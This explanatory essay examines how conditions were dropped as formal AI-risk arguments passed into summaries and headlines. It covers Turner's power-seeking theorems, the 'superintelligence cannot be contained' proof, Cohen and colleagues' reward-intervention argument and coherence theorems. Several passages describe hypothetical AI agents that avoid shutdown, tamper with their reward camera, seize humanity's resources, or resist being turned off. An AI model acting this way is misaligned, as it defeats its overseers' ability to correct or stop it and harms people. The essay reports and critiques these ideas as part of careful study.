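The robot can shut down at A or go to the hub and choose between B and C. Suppose an engineer has read its code and is 95% sure that A has the highest reward, with the remaining 5% split evenly between B and C. The engineer should expect an optimal robot to shut down. Permuting the three outcomes gives two other beliefs, with the 95% on B or on C, and someone who held either of those should expect the robot to go to the hub. The sentence in the abstract is therefore true, because one should expect the robot to seek power under two of the three beliefs, even though the engineer should expect it to shut down.

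"Most prior beliefs" is a count of beliefs, including many that nobody with the engineer's evidence would hold, but it sounds like "almost whatever you happen to believe". Knowing the reward function can change the prediction, and the parenthesis adds to the confusion because it can suggest otherwise. In an example from the body of Turner and colleagues' preprint, the agent goes left with probability 1 if the only reward is for a state on the left, even though most reward functions favour going right.

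Some of the broader wording is justified because the theorem came to need fewer assumptions. In the blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner summarised the 2019 paper as a result for reward that is distributed fairly among the states, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. By 2021 the theorem no longer needed that assumption, which justified a wider claim about distributions. The phrase "one should expect" is still a problem because it presents a count as advice about what to believe.

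Turner and colleagues changed the sentence for the 2021 version, published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They wrote that, in such environments, seeking power by keeping options available is optimal for most reward functions. This wording is much closer to the theorem because it doesn't mention anyone's beliefs and it describes what seeking power involves.

The NeurIPS abstract also has a small change in the opposite direction. The preprint's opening sentence was about agents seeking power in pursuit of "their objectives". In the conference version, the phrase is "the objectives we specify for them". This makes people think of the reward functions that developers write, but the count gives no specific information about those functions. The abstract of the January 2023 version has "their objectives" again. Authors often change such phrases for style, so the change may mean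 little, but it shows how a few words of background can suggest an application that the theorem doesn't have.

### Turner's blog posts

Turner also explained the theorems in blog posts, where he had more room and wrote less formally. The title of one post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, includes the mathematical setting and the word "often", both of which the paper's title lacks, but leaves out "optimal". Readers who know only the post's title could easily think that the result covers any agent in an MDP. Those who know only the paper's title can see that the result is about optimal policies, but not that it is about MDPs.

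In *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner begins informally, saying that gaining power over the environment certainly seems instrumentally convergent, and that one can formalize this and prove things about it. He then asks whether, and when, gaining money or avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal. The post's summary of the 2019 result includes the condition about how reward is distributed, which the paper's title leaves out.

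The post originally contained proof sketches for cases where the states' rewards are not drawn independently from one distribution. Turner later decided that the real theorems would look different from what he had expected, so he removed the sketches and left a note explaining why. He also added a note recommending a newer post instead. Blog posts are easy to correct in this way, but the corrections don't reach people who read the original sketches and never returned to the post.

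Turner softened the language of another early post because one relationship in it was partly tautological, or true by definition. This is an easy mistake to make with POWER. It is defined as the average ability to achieve goals, so "power helps with many goals" follows from the definition and isn't a discovery about machines. The claim that most reward functions make it optimal to *choose* the action that leads to more POWER needs a proof, and it isn't always true. Turner himself noted, when discussing the car on the one-way street, that the optimal action may not be the one that seeks power. A summary that confuses the definition with the theorem makes the theorem seem more obvious and more general than it is.

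### The dispute over how to cite the paper

The critic who came up with the one-way street also advised readers not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument in AI alignment. Turner objected strongly, saying he disagreed with nearly everything in the critic's comment or thought it attacked claims he hadn't made. He asked whether the critic had read the cautions in his post and in the seventh version of the paper.

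The critic had read the cautions and quoted the sentence about superintelligent agents, but argued that the title could still give the impression that the paper proved a core argument for existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The critic also pointed to a prominent sceptic of AI safety arguments, who seemed to have concluded from an early version of the paper that it formalised the instrumental convergence thesis.

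That is only one reader, and "formalised" is weaker than "proved". It is also close to what Turner and colleagues were trying to do. Their 2021 preprint describes the claim that power is useful for many goals as a specific instance of the instrumental convergence thesis, and it quotes Bostrom's statement of the thesis in full, including his step from usefulness to pursuit. The theorem formalises something like the part about usefulness, but a reader told that it formalises "the instrumental convergence thesis" will probably assume that it covers pursuit too.

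Turner replied that the sceptic had seen an earlier version, and that the two of them had since discussed the newer results and their limitations. He still agreed with the critic's advice, which had been useful a year before, when the paper was very different, but he no longer thought anyone needed to mention it. He said he had taken more care over hedging than he could recall seeing in most other work, and he wasn't interested in adding more unless someone found a specific and blatant oversight.

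Turner had the stronger case on trained systems. The paper's first version had no disclaimer, but by the seventh, the introduction and conclusion both included warnings that the results don't apply to learned policies. The sentence about superintelligence could hardly be blunter.

The critic did report a specific oversight about environments, though. The main claim applies only to a particular set of MDPs, and the critic could find no reasonably simple description of that set or explanation of why it was useful to prove things about it. By the critic's count, readers had to get through about 19 non-trivial definitions to work out what the set was.

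Turner conceded much of this. He wrote out a general principle for agents that maximise average reward, which combined the requirements about copied options and separate destinations, and he agreed that the paper needed to include it. He said he had focused on survival because it automatically keeps the destinations separate, so he could leave out details that would have taken up limited page space.

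Even a rough version of the principle in the introduction would have warned readers that the theorem isn't about environments in general. Conference papers have page limits, and survival is the case most people care about, but Turner stated the principle in only a few lines of a comment. The critic thought Turner's version was still too simple for environments with randomness, and by January 2023 the paper included a warning about that.

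### Other people's summaries, and a sequel

In September 2021, on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2021) interviewed Turner about the paper. Filan accurately introduced Turner's research as an analysis of AI agents in terms of the range of goals they can achieve. The episode's written description goes further, presenting the research as a way to better evaluate how likely certain stories about AI are and how to prevent them. The theorems could contribute to such an evaluation, but they don't supply a likelihood without a premise about how systems get their goals. The description doesn't indicate that such a premise is needed.

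Researchers can also leave out a condition when they summarize their own result. At the start of their 2022 abstract, Turner and Tadepalli recall the earlier result in one sentence, saying that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping options open and staying alive. They immediately add two of the most important limits on the theorem, which are that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

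But the 2021 abstracts limited the result to environments with certain symmetries, and this one omits that condition, so the result seems to hold in every fully observable environment. Taken literally, that is false, because the one-way street is fully observable and most reward functions there make it optimal to drive on and give up options. Turner and Tadepalli were introducing a new paper and didn't need to restate the old theorem exactly, but other people quote abstracts, and someone who relied on this one would think the theorem was broader than it is.

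An explainer on AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, also used the theorems to support a claim that went beyond them. A reader pointed this out in the comments, and the writer agreed to add a caveat. Nobody defended the over-reading, and one comment was enough to correct it. The correction depended on the page allowing comments and on a reader knowing the theorems well enough to notice the problem.

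### Which step lost which condition

The theorem became the slogan that AI will seek power over several steps. Each title, abstract or summary keeps some of the theorem's conditions and drops others.

| Short form | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's later title | Optimality | Every condition on the environment |
| Title of Turner's main blog post | The MDP setting | Optimality |
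| Conclusion of the 2020 version | Optimality and farsightedness | The limits of the model, when it moves to "the real world" |
| Abstract of the 2021 preprint | Optimality and the symmetries | The difference between counting beliefs and having evidence for one |
| Opening of the 2022 abstract by Turner and Tadepalli | Optimality and full observability | The symmetries |

Of the theorems' assumptions, optimality was kept most often, and only the blog title omits it. Readers can still overlook it, because in ordinary English "optimal" just means "very good". Even someone who quotes the title word for word can read "optimal policies" as "what a very good AI would do", and so mistake a theorem about the best possible behaviour under a reward function for a prediction about future machines.

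## How did press coverage turn two formal arguments into claims that AI cannot be controlled?

Writers dropped the conditions of the power-seeking theorems mainly in papers, blog posts and explainers for fairly specialised readers. Two other formal arguments reached the general public through press releases and news stories. One is a 2021 theorem about what an algorithm can check, which journalists reported as a finding that nobody could control a superintelligence. The other is a 2022 argument from six stated assumptions, which journalists turned into the headline that AI will eliminate humanity.

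### The containment proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it correctly for every case. A modern version of the argument supposes that somebody has written a perfect checker. You could then write a program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. It loops forever if the checker's output is "stops", and it stops if the output is "runs forever". When this program is given its own text, the checker's output about it is wrong either way, so there can be no perfect checker.

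Alfonseca and colleagues add one step, a program called HaltHarm that takes another program T and an input I. It runs T on I, and if T ever stops, it runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. A Turing machine, the idealised computer in these proofs, has no contact with the outside world, so running T alone can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops.

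Suppose an algorithm, Harm, could determine for every program and every input whether running the program would harm people. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would show whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist. This is Theorem 1, and the proof is correct. If T were, for example, a program that searched for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stopped if it found one, Harm would also settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that there is no such number.

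Very little of the proof is about harm. If you replace HarmHumans with a routine that plays a song, the same proof shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever play the song. The core of the argument goes back to Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, as researchers pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues state it too broadly, as covering any property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Having more than ten states is such a property, but an algorithm can check it by counting the states. The mistake doesn't affect Theorem 1, which has its own proof.

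### From every program to one machine

Theorem 1 is about all programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues use Assumption 2 to apply it to superintelligence, the subject of the paper's title. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They also assume that the superintelligent machine's inputs from the world include everything a universal machine can run, and that its programming language contains an operation that harms humans. They conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable.

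The corollary's proof applies to a particular machine only if that machine would actually run whatever program it came across, including T followed by HarmHumans. Being able to run any program is not enough. A machine that could run such a program but never does poses no danger by this argument, and its designers may be able to prove that it never does.

The paper defines a superintelligent machine as one that is programmable, takes in the state of the world, acts on the world, and can simulate a universal Turing machine. Intelligence isn't part of this definition either. An office computer with a camera and an electronic door lock nearly meets it, except that its memory is finite. If the corollary showed that nobody could control a superintelligence, it would show much the same about the office computer.

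CSER's response includes a much simpler program, which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who can read the code can see that it will stop and harm nobody. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which rules out a method that works for every program. People who build AI want to know about the particular program they are building. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

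A single case can't be undecidable in the technical sense. For any one program and input, either an algorithm that always outputs "harmful" or one that always outputs "harmless" gives the right answer. We may not know which, and finding out may be extremely hard, but this is an ordinary difficulty that a proof, a test or a better method might overcome.

The paper's own example shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all those with a given number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with the five-state case, where about 40 machines remained that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case with a computer-checked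 proof. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves explain that undecidability allows such solutions, but that the algorithms must keep getting more complex as the number of states grows.

### What the paper concedes

Just after the corollary, Alfonseca and colleagues concede a point that removes most of its practical force. They note that researchers have made progress on other incomputable problems of practical importance, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate solutions. For containment, they write, the best case is therefore "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A one-in-a-trillion chance of error would be consistent with everything they prove, though the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could achieve it.

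The errors could also all be false alarms. Under the paper's definition, a control strategy has to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. An algorithm that blocks everything never lets any harm through, and it fails the definition only because it blocks harmless programs. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a more useful algorithm that runs a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless, and blocks it if an hour passes without one. This algorithm would still depend on a good definition of harm and an accurate model of the world, and the designers of the radar at Thule had left the moon out of their model. It might also block so much that the AI was useless.

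Alfonseca and colleagues then dismiss the most obvious way around their result. They say that formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that this approach "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that programmers would write a superintelligence in a language that can express any program, and would give it powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

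This missing premise gets only a few sentences. A language that can express any program can also express simple ones, such as a program that prints "I am not dangerous". CSER mentions that researchers have formally verified an operating system, a much bigger program. Alfonseca and colleagues may still be right that nobody will ever verify a system as complicated as a superintelligence, but that would be because of the system's size and messiness, and they haven't proved it.

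They come close to agreeing at the end of the paper. They write that we run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident for all practical purposes that none of them will start a nuclear war. They say it isn't obvious that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, and that computability theory cannot answer the question. That page gives a fairly accurate idea of the result.

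### From "contained" to "controlled"

The Max Planck Society, the German research organisation whose Berlin institute employed two of the authors, issued a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The release opens with the claim that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". It leaves out both Assumption 2 and the concession about error rates, and includes only near the end the statement that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

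It also replaces "contain" with "control". Containment in the paper means running a perfect harm checker and acting on the result. Controlling an AI could also mean giving it decent goals, limiting its equipment, supervising it or switching it off. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss such methods, using a list from Bostrom, and describe how they could fail, but the discussion is informal and no theorem covers it. Their terminology made the substitution easy, because they call the second half of containment, in which an algorithm blocks or allows a program once the harm checker has finished, the "control problem".

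In the release, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that a containment algorithm could inadvertently halt its own operations, and you wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This is hard to follow, but he seems to mean that a checker might never finish, and that you couldn't distinguish such a checker from a slow one. That is a real difficulty for a perfect checker. For an imperfect one, the solution is to set a time limit and keep the AI off if time runs out.

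News of the result spread within days. IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by another author's institute in Madrid, reused most of the release, including its strongest sentence. TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) was more careful than either institute's account. Its headline was about algorithms, and the story quoted the sentence from the paper's abstract that contains the assumption. The headline of Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) continued, "New Study Says 'No'".

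| Where | Wording | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's title | "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" | None |
| The paper's abstract | Strict containment is "theoretically (and practically) impossible" | The machine contains every program |
| The paper, after the corollary | "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" | This is the best case |
| The paper, on restricted programs | They "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence" | None |
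| Max Planck Society | "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI" | "No single algorithm", near the end |
| TNW's headline | "Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI" | Only algorithms |
| Synced's headline | "New Study Says 'No'" | None |

The claim of *practical* impossibility began in the paper and got stronger between versions. In a 2016 preprint with the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called strict containment theoretically and practically "infeasible". The word in the 2021 abstract is "impossible". Yet the 2021 version is more careful in almost every other way. It adds "total" before "containment" in the abstract, a note that some programs are predictable despite the halting problem, and the passage on error rates. An arbitrarily small error rate is hard to reconcile with "practically impossible", and the abstract is the part most people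 read.

The authors also supplied the unconditional title and the dismissal of restricted programs. The Max Planck Society's release added the word "control" and left out the assumption that the machine can run any program, so a journalist who worked only from the release could not have learned that the result depended on it.

In January 2021, ScienceAlert ran a story headlined "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI", which answered the question of whether we could control such a machine with "Almost definitely not". Mind Matters (2021), a news site on AI, reprinted that passage under the headline "Researchers: It Would Be Impossible To Control Super AI" and attributed it to the paper's media release. The passage is not in the Max Planck release, but readers could easily have taken it for the scientists' own summary. When ScienceAlert ran the story again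 in June 2023 (Nield, 2023), it added a mention of ChatGPT and changed "Show" in the headline to "Suggest", but kept the word "Impossible".

Coverage of the preprint had been better in that it acknowledged the argument's limits. In 2016, a reporter for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, wrote that it would be impossible to contain a superintelligent AI, but added that this was all theory and no guarantee about the material world. The reporter also saw the main gap in the argument, which is that even if one algorithm can't predict what another will do, people may still be able to build the second one to behave properly. Alfonseca replied by email that he believed it "would not be feasible" to make sure a superintelligent AI never caused harm. He may be right, but his theorem does not address feasibility.

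### The Cambridge response

CSER published its response on February 25, 2021, about six weeks after the first headlines. It wrote partly for the public, because many popular summaries had presented the paper as proof that complex AI systems must have unintended consequences. If that were true, CSER argued, people would have to move resources out of formal verification and AI safety research.

CSER's main objection is to Assumption 2. Alfonseca and colleagues knew that Theorem 1 was about arbitrary programs, so they added the assumption to apply it to a single machine. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI better than people at every task people routinely face wouldn't need to run them. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out,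 and nobody concludes that they are unpredictable in principle.

Designers can make questions about a system decidable in several ways. Some programming languages allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin, so every program in such a language stops. A time limit has the same effect in any language. A standard neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations to turn one input into one output, and a cap on the length of a chatbot's answer guarantees that the whole answer finishes as well. With the chatbot's random choices switched off, you could even try every input of up to a hundred words to decide whether any of them would make it produce a particular forbidden sentence.

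Nobody will try every input, because with a vocabulary of ten thousand words there are about 10^400 of them. The obstacle is the amount of work, which cleverer methods can sometimes reduce enormously, whereas no method can get around undecidability. A news report that confuses the two presents a research problem as one that can never be solved.

AI systems that write programs and then run them are a harder case for CSER's argument than most systems of 2021, because the programs could be almost anything. Designers can still impose a time limit and restrict what the programs can access, but neither measure guarantees that the results will be harmless once people act on them. In its response, CSER acknowledges that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when their behaviour is predictable in principle, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

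### Six assumptions about reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, published in *AI Magazine* in 2022, is an argument in prose about reinforcement learning agents. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explained it for general readers in an article that The Decoder republished. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward, and the agent has to learn how to increase the reward.

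Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which, it could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, and the agent would then try to control what the camera sees. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. People need some of that energy to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that if the agent is advanced enough, it will win the competition for it and leave none for us.

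In a later essay on the paper, Cohen's *AI x-risk greater than 35%*, he restates the six assumptions. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will come up with hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. When an advanced agent has to plan without knowing everything, it will probably see what it could gain or lose by finding out more, and choose rationally in light of that.
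3. It is not likely to be strongly biased from the start against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal (the camera), in favour of the one its designers intended (the box).
4. Experiments to tell the two hypotheses apart are possible, and cheap whichever of them is true.
5. If we can't find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action available.
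6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

Most of these assumptions contain "likely" or "probably", so the argument can't make its conclusion certain even if all six are true. Some are also easy to violate on purpose. Cohen discusses an agent shut in a sealed room with its operator, and agents that care only about the near future, for which an experiment takes up too much of the time they care about. He agrees that a program that has only seen chessboards would probably violate the third assumption, since "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis for it than one about computer memory.

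The first assumption leaves the most unstated. It looks like a modest claim about intelligence, but Cohen meant it to include the claim that the agent will deliberately investigate where its reward comes from. Turner and others deny that trained systems must care about reward in this way. One commenter on the essay compared such a system to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel wonderful but avoids them because they would change what he wants. Cohen answered that an agent that has to learn what earns reward in one new video game after another must be trying to get reward, whatever its deeper motive. He conceded that his wording of the assumption had not made this clear and said he regretted it.

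### "Will", "unavoidable" and "soon"

On September 6, 2022, Cohen wrote on Twitter that "under the conditions we have identified", an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". He added that this conclusion was much stronger than that of any previous publication. IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe* quoted Cohen below the headline but left out the condition, which was easy to cut because it opened his sentence.

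Other headlines also changed the claim. Motherboard dropped both the assumptions and the word "likely" in its headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. Tangermann kept "likely" in the headline *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind* and included Cohen's conditions in the story. The Independent's headline, *'Existential catastrophe' caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*, added the idea that nothing could be done. BGR's headline was *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind*, and its story printed Cohen's tweet, with its condition, further down.

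"Unavoidable" and "soon" contradict the authors. Motherboard's article, unlike its headline, included the paper's description of almost all of its assumptions as "contestable or conceivably avoidable". Cohen says in the University of Oxford's announcement, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, that there is still plenty of time before such agents exist. The announcement is more careful than the Max Planck release, but that was evidently not enough to produce careful headlines. It has "could" in the title and "subject to several assumptions" in the first paragraph, and it raises the question of whether researchers can design agents that avoid those assumptions.

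Cohen's interview with Motherboard probably contributed to the claim that AI cannot be controlled. He said that in a world with finite resources there is "unavoidable competition" for them, and that you shouldn't expect to win against something that can outfox you at every turn. These statements follow from the argument's assumptions, but in a news story they sound like a forecast.

The public dispute about the coverage was over DeepMind's name in the headline. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, the company objected because Hutter, who worked there, had written the paper as a professor at the Australian National University. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard, which changes headlines only for factual errors, kept the headline and added the company's statement to the article. There was some basis for naming DeepMind, since the paper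 had listed the affiliation. There was much less for the phrase "will eliminate humanity", but Vice reports no request to correct it.

In their own article, Cohen and Hutter restore the condition, claiming that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning system is likely to go wrong "if it satisfies a handful of plausible assumptions". They ask researchers to design advanced agents that violate the assumptions, and policymakers to consider laws against agents that satisfy them.

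Cohen's essay, written for a prize competition, goes further and tries to defend the missing premise. It begins by telling busy readers that professional computer scientists had certified the paper's argument as valid. Commenters disputed that peer review certifies this. A valid argument can still have false assumptions, so Cohen estimated how likely each one was to fail. He chose numbers he considered too optimistic, to get a lower limit on the risk. He gave up to a 48% chance that human institutions would stop the dangerous kinds of AI, which is far from "unavoidable". He gave only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers would violate at least one of the six assumptions, since a single agent that satisfied them all would be enough for a catastrophe. Adding up all the ways to survive gave him at most a 61% chance of survival, and so at least a 39% chance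 of catastrophe if such AI is developed.

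## Where did the claim that theorems make capable AI a utility maximiser come from?

Readers could check the headlines about containment and catastrophe against two published papers, but there is no such paper for the slogan that capable agents must maximise expected utility. The slogan spread through talks and essays that cited "the expected utility theorem" or a whole family of theorems. The best-known of these, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, applies only to agents whose preferences already satisfy four conditions.

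### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a bicycle and a 30% chance of a pencil. Getting the bicycle for certain also counts as a lottery. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
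- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same.

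Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if you can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

Suppose an agent prefers a bicycle to a book, and the book to a pencil. We can assign the bicycle a utility of 1 and the pencil 0. The completeness and continuity axioms guarantee that the agent finds the book exactly as good as some gamble between the bicycle and the pencil. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the bicycle, the book's utility is 0.7. Independence then lets us replace the book with this gamble in any other lottery, so an even chance of the book or the pencil is as good as a 35% chance of the bicycle and a 65% chance of the pencil. Every lottery over the three prizes is equivalent in this way to some chance of the bicycle,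 with the pencil otherwise, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance.

This procedure starts with preferences and uses utilities to describe them, which is why mathematicians call the result a representation theorem. The theorem gives no reason to think a particular person or machine satisfies the axioms, and it doesn't address losing money or being outwitted. If an agent violates an axiom, it follows only that no utility function fits its preferences.

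### Money pumps

The usual argument for the axioms is that someone who breaks them can lose money through their own choices. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then swap for onions, and then for mushrooms, both for free. They end up with the slice they started with and a penny less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. They call the person's strategy dominated because another available strategy (here, keeping the first slice) was better in some respect and worse in none.

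Yudkowsky adapted his example for the independence axiom from an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it has less.

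To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky adds a switch with two settings, A for the certain $1 million and B for the 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss decides whether you get nothing or whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands in your favour, A means a certain $1 million again, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

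You lose the pennies only if somebody offers both trades and you accept the first without thinking about the second. If you saw that you would switch back after the toss, you could leave the switch alone and keep both pennies, even though your preferences would still violate independence. Philosophers have built better money pumps that rule out some of these ways to avoid the loss, but all of them need premises about which trades the agent will face and how it will choose. You can prove a theorem by assuming those premises, but whether they are true of any real machine is an open question.

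Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller risk. That may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk for its penny. Bales thinks a machine built to promote wellbeing might well behave this way if the terrible outcome were infinite suffering. An agent could therefore be safe from every known money pump and still not be an expected utility maximiser.

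### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this argument into the debate about AI. On September 9, 2007, he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI, about how self-improving machines would behave. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) says that the economists had started from axioms, but that it is hard to argue that a system that evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular list of axioms. He had therefore reformulated the argument in terms of "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources with no benefit from its own point of view.

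His first example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who wastes time and energy going round in circles. He also described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. He didn't go through every case of the full theorem, but he briefly described two others that he considered much more important: choices with known odds, such as a bet on roulette, and choices without known odds, such as a bet on a horse race. In these, he said, a bookmaker can offer bets that you willingly accept and that lose you money whatever happens. He then stated, as a theorem, that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent".

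Less than six months later, Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk on what he called the basic AI drives at an AI conference in Memphis. He had built his reformulation because the axioms were hard to defend, but in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript that he approved, he presents it as part of the classical theorem. According to "the remarkable expected utility theorem", which he traces to von Neumann and later economists, "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility"; otherwise, it is vulnerable to exploitation. The 2008 paper behind the talk describes the theorem in much the same way.

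The rest of his case was a prediction that a machine able to examine and rewrite itself will look for every possible weakness and have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Evolution and markets, he argued, remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He then asked the audience to proceed "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational", and concluded that even a chess robot would resist being turned off and try to steal resources. The condition about resources and the assumption of rationality are both in the transcript, but they are much less memorable than a remarkable theorem about any agent.

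In *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the mathematical appendix to Omohundro's 2007 paper and found two axioms missing, continuity and completeness. Completeness is missing because Omohundro shows that an agent without vulnerabilities has no circular preferences, then treats the agent as if it could rank everything. An agent can have no circular preferences and still be unable to rank some options. Ancestry is a similar case, since nobody is their own ancestor and your ancestors' ancestors are also yours, but ancestry doesn't put you and your cousin in any order.

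People who assessed Omohundro's forecast still traced it to the 1940s theorem. *AI prediction case study 5*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists among his key assumptions that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function, and gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the basis.

### Yudkowsky's family of theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wrote his essay for Arbital, a site that explained technical subjects. He rests the claim on many theorems instead of one. After the pizza example, he writes that it is "just one instance of a large family of coherence theorems", all pointing to the same properties. He never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorems he names are Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. He describes Wald's theorem as the real argument for expected utility,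 as far as he understands it. He says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration, and doesn't know even 5% of the variants in the family.

Yudkowsky goes further in a footnote, writing, "Nothing we're walking through here is really a coherence theorem per se." He calls the examples intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist. But the main text makes a much stronger claim, that not being viewable as an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". The essay concludes more cautiously that if we need an "interim answer" to what an advanced machine might look like to us "by default and barring special cases", expected utility is the one obvious candidate.

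Another Arbital page, *Coherence theorems*, makes a similar jump within a few lines. It uses an example about wasted taxi fares to suggest that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" connecting incoherent behaviour with dominated strategies. The next paragraph begins by saying that, broadly speaking, this is the sort of thing coherence theorems establish.

Thornley looked up the theorems that people cite. None of them is the theorem in the slogan.

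| Theorem | What it starts from | What follows | Is it about avoidable losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms | A utility function that fits them | No |
| Savage | Preferences that satisfy a different list of axioms | A utility function and a set of probabilities | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | The beliefs work like probabilities | No |
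| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | Beliefs that break the rules of probability lead to a sure loss | Yes, but only for beliefs |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over results | A policy that isn't dominated maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

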